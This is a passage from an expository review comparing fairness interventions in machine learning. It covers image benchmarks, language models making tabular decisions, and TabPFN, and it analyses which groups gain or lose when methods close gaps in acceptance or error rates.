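The penalty removed two-thirds of the equalized-odds gap and lowered accuracy by one point, so the unconstrained network is not better on both measures. This result also shows that inprocessing can work on new images despite the risk of overfitting. *OxonFair* widened the equalized-odds gap, probably because the benchmark selected every method's settings by each group's accuracy.

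On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, *OxonFair* left gaps of less than one point on both equalized odds and demographic parity, with an AUROC as high as the baseline's. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks the images, not how good its final decisions are, and the benchmark doesn't report accuracy for this dataset. A classifier that labeled almost every lesion benign would also have tiny gaps.

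Improvements on validation data can also fail to carry over to test data. Deep feature reweighting was more accurate than the baseline for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the seven test sets.

The benchmark also covers large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, but it does not compare preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing on them. It tests models from 2024 and 2025 without further training. Gemma 3 was more accurate than the tuned baseline at recognizing gender in faces (97.3% against 92.8%) and had a smaller gap between racial groups, but it was much less accurate at recognizing wavy hair. Larger models were not consistently fairer. In the LLaVA family, the average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points as model size increased from 7 to 34 billion parameters.

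Only two fairness methods were tested on pretrained vision-language models, both for CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions. One reduced CLIP's equalized-odds gap on CelebA from 16.3 to 4.3 points and lowered accuracy by two points. The other had almost no effect.

### Language models that decide from tables

A bank could also describe an applicant in words and ask a language model for a decision. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with eight conventional fairness methods: three preprocessing, one inprocessing, two postprocessing and two that combine several models. It used the Adult and COMPAS datasets and a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, and averaged the conventional methods' results over four base models.

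In the language-model experiments, GPT-4o-mini received 16 solved examples with each case. Eight prompting methods varied the examples, for instance by balancing the groups, changing some labels or searching for a set that gave fair and accurate answers. On average, the conventional methods had 48 to 60% smaller gaps than the prompting methods, depending on the measure, and 11% higher accuracy in relative terms. Against four stronger models, including GPT-5, the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons on the Adult dataset.

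These averages include weak prompting methods, such as picking examples at random. Individual results are closer, as these figures for Adult and sex show.

| Approach | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, no fairness method | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| Correlation tuning (preprocessing) | 0.845 | 0.133 | 0.028 |
| Adversarial training (inprocessing) | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
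| Equalized-odds flipping (postprocessing) | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 |
| Reject option (postprocessing) | 0.776 | 0.036 | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best searched examples | 0.817 | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on repaired data | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.016 |

The best prompts were nearly as accurate as equalized-odds flipping and left smaller gaps between groups. But the same prompting method did not work on COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute, where it left a gap of 0.224 in true positive rates.

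Fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights using the full training set, worked better than prompting. The last row of the table shows fine-tuning after Li and colleagues repaired the data with FairMask, a preprocessing method that replaces the recorded sensitive attribute with a predicted one. The resulting model was more accurate than any conventional method in the study and had the smallest true positive gap. Across all tasks, though, fine-tuning was never significantly fairer than conventional methods, and it performed significantly better in only 9 of 24 performance comparisons. The fine-tuning results are also less certain because they come from a single data split. Each combination of task and strategy cost about $8 and took about an hour to train.

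Li and colleagues also investigated why earlier papers had reported better results for prompting. Those papers used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels. Moving from balanced to random samples of 512 people raised the average acceptance gap by 138% and the true positive gap by 50%.

Most of the first increase is expected. In a balanced test set, men and women are equally likely to have high incomes, so a perfect model has no acceptance gap, whereas on the full Adult data it would have a gap of about 20 points. A group's true positive rate does not depend on how many of its members are in the test set, so the second increase is probably mostly noise. A random sample of 512 contains only about 20 high-earning women, compared with 128 in a balanced sample.

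Li and colleagues tested all three stages only on conventional models. For the language models, they changed the prompts and training data but did not postprocess the outputs. For the conventional models, the postprocessing methods were flipping and the reject option, so the study did not test thresholds chosen freely for each group.

### A pretrained model for tables

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on about 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts labels for other rows, much as a language model learns from examples in a prompt. *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?* (Schiffman, 2025) tested whether this pretraining makes TabPFN's predictions fairer.

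The paper's main comparison is misleading. It reports that logistic regression with group thresholds had a true positive gap of 0.029 on Adult, compared with 0.099 for TabPFN, and presents this as evidence against the more advanced model. But only the logistic regression had group thresholds. The paper's own results allow a fair comparison:

| Model | Accuracy, no thresholds | Gap | Accuracy, group thresholds | Gap |
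|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.852 | 0.102 | 0.836 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN | 0.859 | 0.099 | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.874 | 0.084 | 0.861 | 0.013 |

With the same intervention, TabPFN was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and their gaps were almost equal. Gradient boosting did better than both. Pretraining did not remove the gap, as Schiffman says, but the results don't suggest that it made the gap worse. The results also don't show how the stages rank, because group thresholds were the only intervention.

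The COMPAS results are harder to trust. The thresholds were supposed to equalize the true positive rates, but the gaps still ranged from 0.43 to 0.68 with them, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 without them. Gaps that large after correction suggest a problem with the groups or the code, so the paper's Adult results are more useful.

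## Who gains and who loses when the gap between groups closes?

Two models at the same point on the usual chart of accuracy against fairness violation can treat many applicants differently. The violation is a difference between groups, so it doesn't show whether the worse-off group gained, the better-off group lost, or both. It also doesn't show which members of a group got a different decision.

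### Three ways to equalize acceptance

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each group and accepts 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Twelve of the 20 people just above the threshold in A would repay, as would 8 of the 20 just below it in B. Those who would repay are spread evenly within each set of 20. The lender can achieve demographic parity by accepting the 20 from B, refusing the 20 from A, or accepting ten of those from B and refusing ten of those from A.

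| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Good borrowers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 60 | 40 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Raise B | 60 | 60 | 88 | 0.78 |
| Lower A | 40 | 40 | 68 | 0.78 |
| Change both | 50 | 50 | 78 | 0.78 |

All three corrections are equally accurate and close the gap between the groups. But raising group B's approval rate results in 120 loans, while lowering group A's results in only 80 and helps no one in B.

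Most methods are designed to keep as much accuracy as possible, which usually means changing decisions in both groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that reversing the least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. With real scores, the lender would lose less accuracy by reversing the ten least certain decisions in each group than by reversing the twenty least certain in one.

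Mittelstadt and colleagues say a method levels down when it makes a better-off group worse off and the loss isn't needed to help anyone else. Their example is a cancer-screening model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developer can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by flagging fewer white patients. The model then misses some of their cancers that it would have caught, and no Black patient benefits.

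### Gains and losses on tabular data

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how eight fairness methods affected each group. They used five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit, and four base models, for 44 tasks in total. They ran each method 20 times per task and recorded every group's acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. They counted a rise in any of the three as a benefit to the group, because even an unqualified person who is accepted gets the favorable decision.

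In the 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, the better-off group's acceptance rate fell significantly in 52% of tests and rose in 7%. The worse-off group's acceptance rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The table shows average changes for four of the methods, in percentage points. FairSMOTE adds artificial training examples to balance the groups and labels, and removes labels it classifies as biased.

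| Method | Stage | Acceptance, better-off group | Acceptance, worse-off group | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Preprocessing | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| FairSMOTE | Preprocessing | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| Adversarial training | Inprocessing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Equalized-odds flipping | Postprocessing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |

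Chen, Li and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum trade-off, in which one group's gains come with corresponding losses for another. The two groups' rates do move in opposite directions, but by different amounts. Adversarial training lowered the better-off group's acceptance rate about four times as much as it raised the other group's, while FairSMOTE raised the worse-off group's rate nearly twice as much as it lowered the other's. The groups also differ in size, so equal changes in their rates would affect different numbers of people.

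With two sensitive attributes, such as sex and race, the least privileged of the four groups gained acceptance in 57 of 84 tests and lost it in 4. The most privileged lost it in 41 and gained it in 15. The second most privileged group gained it in 23 and lost it in 25.

To avoid the losses, Chen, Li and colleagues applied MirrorFair only to the worse-off group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. MirrorFair trains one model on the real data and another on an altered copy, then combines their predictions. In 19 of 32 tasks, this gave the better-off group a higher acceptance rate than applying MirrorFair to everyone. The worse-off group did about as well either way, and accuracy was usually unchanged.

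However, the gap in acceptance rates was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks and smaller in only one. The restricted version also raised the overall acceptance rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. It avoids taking favorable decisions away from one group by making more of them overall, which is possible for a lender with spare funds but not for an employer with ten vacancies.

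They also tried lowering the worse-off group's threshold until its acceptance rate matched the other group's. This was significantly less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks and more accurate in none.

### When every group loses

Earlier studies of images and text found worse results. Zietlow and colleagues tested existing methods on 13 attributes in the CelebA photographs, and every method lowered accuracy for both men and women. All but one also lowered true positive rates, even though several aimed to equalize those rates. Maheshwari and others (2023) studied images and text with several sensitive attributes and found that methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

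This damage looks like an ordinary trade-off on the usual chart, because accuracy and the fairness violation both fall. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group.

They also showed that this accuracy can improve. They generated artificial photographs by blending similar real ones, adding more for whichever group the network was currently performing worst on. With groups defined by both gender and the correct answer, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so the better-served groups lost some accuracy.

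Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that tabular methods avoid this problem because their effects carry over better from training data to new data. The researchers' models still made errors on 9% of the training records, whereas image networks often make almost none. The choice of measures may also explain part of the difference. A group can be accepted more often while the model's decisions about it become less accurate, which counts as a benefit in *Software Fairness Dilemma* but as a loss in a study of accuracy. But the measures can't explain the whole difference, because true positive rates also fell on images.

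The results also depend on how the groups are defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that on some image and text tasks, certain groupings led to worse results than using no fairness method. A gap between two groups was not enough reason to use those groups for the correction.

### Similar scores, different people

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, asked whether methods that perform similarly change decisions about the same people. They trained an unconstrained neural network on each of five tabular datasets, then applied preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing methods. They tuned the methods to similar accuracy and fairness where they could, and compared each method's decisions with the original network's.

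Three of the methods gave these results for demographic parity on Adult:

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Men given the favorable decision | Women given the favorable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Learned fair representations | Preprocessing | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial training | Inprocessing | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject option | Postprocessing | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

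If these were loan decisions, learned fair representations would double women's chances of approval, while the reject option would leave their chances unchanged and refuse two-thirds of the men previously accepted. The version of the reject option that Krco and colleagues used seems to have worked almost entirely by refusing people from the advantaged group. This isn't a general feature of postprocessing, since the reject option normally also accepts more people from the disadvantaged group.

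On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them. For demographic parity on credit-card data, the share was below 2%.

These figures overstate the disagreement, because a single unusual method can lower the overlap. On the credit-card data, the reject option changed 0.4% of decisions and exponentiated gradient changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 2.3%. The methods were also only loosely matched on performance. On Adult, exponentiated gradient was 77.0% accurate, well below the methods in the table.

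Group thresholds, a postprocessing method, changed fewer decisions than any preprocessing or inprocessing method on all five datasets, for both demographic parity and equalized odds. With equalized odds on COMPAS, for example, they changed 11.5% of decisions, compared with 25.1% for adversarial training and 29.9% for exponentiated gradient. They were also about 9 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training and 11 points more than exponentiated gradient.

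Postprocessing was usually more consistent between runs as well. On Adult, group thresholds changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and almost all of these changed in all ten runs. Learned fair representations changed 11.7% on average, but only 2.4% changed every time.

Postprocessing has a built-in advantage on both counts because it adjusts the original network, while the other methods train a new one. Retraining with a different random seed changes some decisions even without a fairness method. A stricter test would measure those changes separately and subtract them. The advantage still matters to a bank that has already tested its model, because postprocessing leaves more of that model's decisions unchanged.

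The gap can also be small overall but large within a subgroup. Among people younger than 26 in the Adult dataset, most of the methods for demographic parity still left one sex with less than half the other's acceptance rate.

### Who moves up within a group

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) argue in *Reranking individuals* that researchers should also examine what happens inside each group. Suppose two methods each accept 50 people from group B, but only 45 people are accepted by both. If the five accepted only by the first method repay as often as the five accepted only by the second, the methods have identical accuracy and identical gaps between groups, yet the outcomes of those ten people depend on which method the bank chooses.

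They compared the order in which models ranked people before and after each intervention, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. These are the results within each sex on Adult:

| Method | Stage | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | Preprocessing | 0.00 | 0.03 |
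| Disparate impact remover | Preprocessing | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training | Inprocessing | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Method by Celis and others | Inprocessing | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Three postprocessing methods | Postprocessing | 1 | 1 |

Even a value of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs of women swapped order. The postprocessing methods have a value of 1 because they don't change the model's scores. For equalized-odds flipping, this overstates how well the order is preserved, because the method can refuse a woman with a high score and accept one with a low score.

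If biased records lower every woman's score by 10%, thresholds of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women restore the fair decisions without changing the ranking among women. Goethals and colleagues proved that reranking people within a group makes sense only if the bias also distorts their order, for example by lowering the scores only of women who took a career break. Most methods rerank people without assuming any such bias.

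The proof assumes that the original model has learned everything it could from the biased data. Real models haven't, so a new ranking may be better than the original. On Adult, adversarial training raised the probability of ranking a high-earning woman above a lower-earning one from 0.81 to 0.83. Learned fair representations reduced it to 0.50, no better than chance, but Goethals and colleagues used default settings throughout, and tuning might have prevented that failure.

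The methods also accepted very different numbers of people. On Adult, learned fair representations gave the favorable decision to 0.5% of people, and the reject option method gave it to 39.3%, while 23.9% actually had high incomes. Goethals and colleagues point out that few organizations could use both models as they stand, because budgets and vacancies usually determine how many people they can accept. They recommend evaluating a model's ranking of people separately from the organization's choice of threshold.

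### When redistribution is the purpose

A loss to the better-off group can be unavoidable or justified. A university with 100 places can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another. The better-off group may also owe its lead to past discrimination or biased labels, in which case the intervention removes an advantage the group shouldn't have had.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this argument for scarce goods and entrenched advantages. Their example is US colleges that have long spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Few colleges could afford to raise every program to that level, so some levelling down is reasonable. They reject the argument in the case of cancer screening, because detecting a white patient's tumor doesn't prevent a doctor from detecting a Black patient's.

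Equal treatment doesn't guarantee that the disadvantaged group gains anything. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971, although they gave Black residents no access to a pool.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A hospital might require its model to detect at least 90% of cancers in each group, which gives it no reason to worsen care for a group already above that level. The hospital still has to handle the extra false alarms that come with raising detection in the groups below it.

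Chen, Li and colleagues raise a political concern, citing research in which people resisted policies they believed would help others at their expense. Such resistance may affect whether an organization adopts a fairness method, but it doesn't show that the redistribution is wrong.

To judge a particular case, a reader needs more than accuracy and a gap:

- each group's acceptance and error rates before and after the intervention
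- the total number of favorable decisions, and whether that number is fixed
- how many people in each group gained or lost a favorable decision
- whether the order within each group changed, and whether independent evidence supports the new order.

Researchers could supply most of this from the predictions they already have. They could also compare methods at the same total number of acceptances, so that no method looks fairer or more accurate just because it accepts more people.
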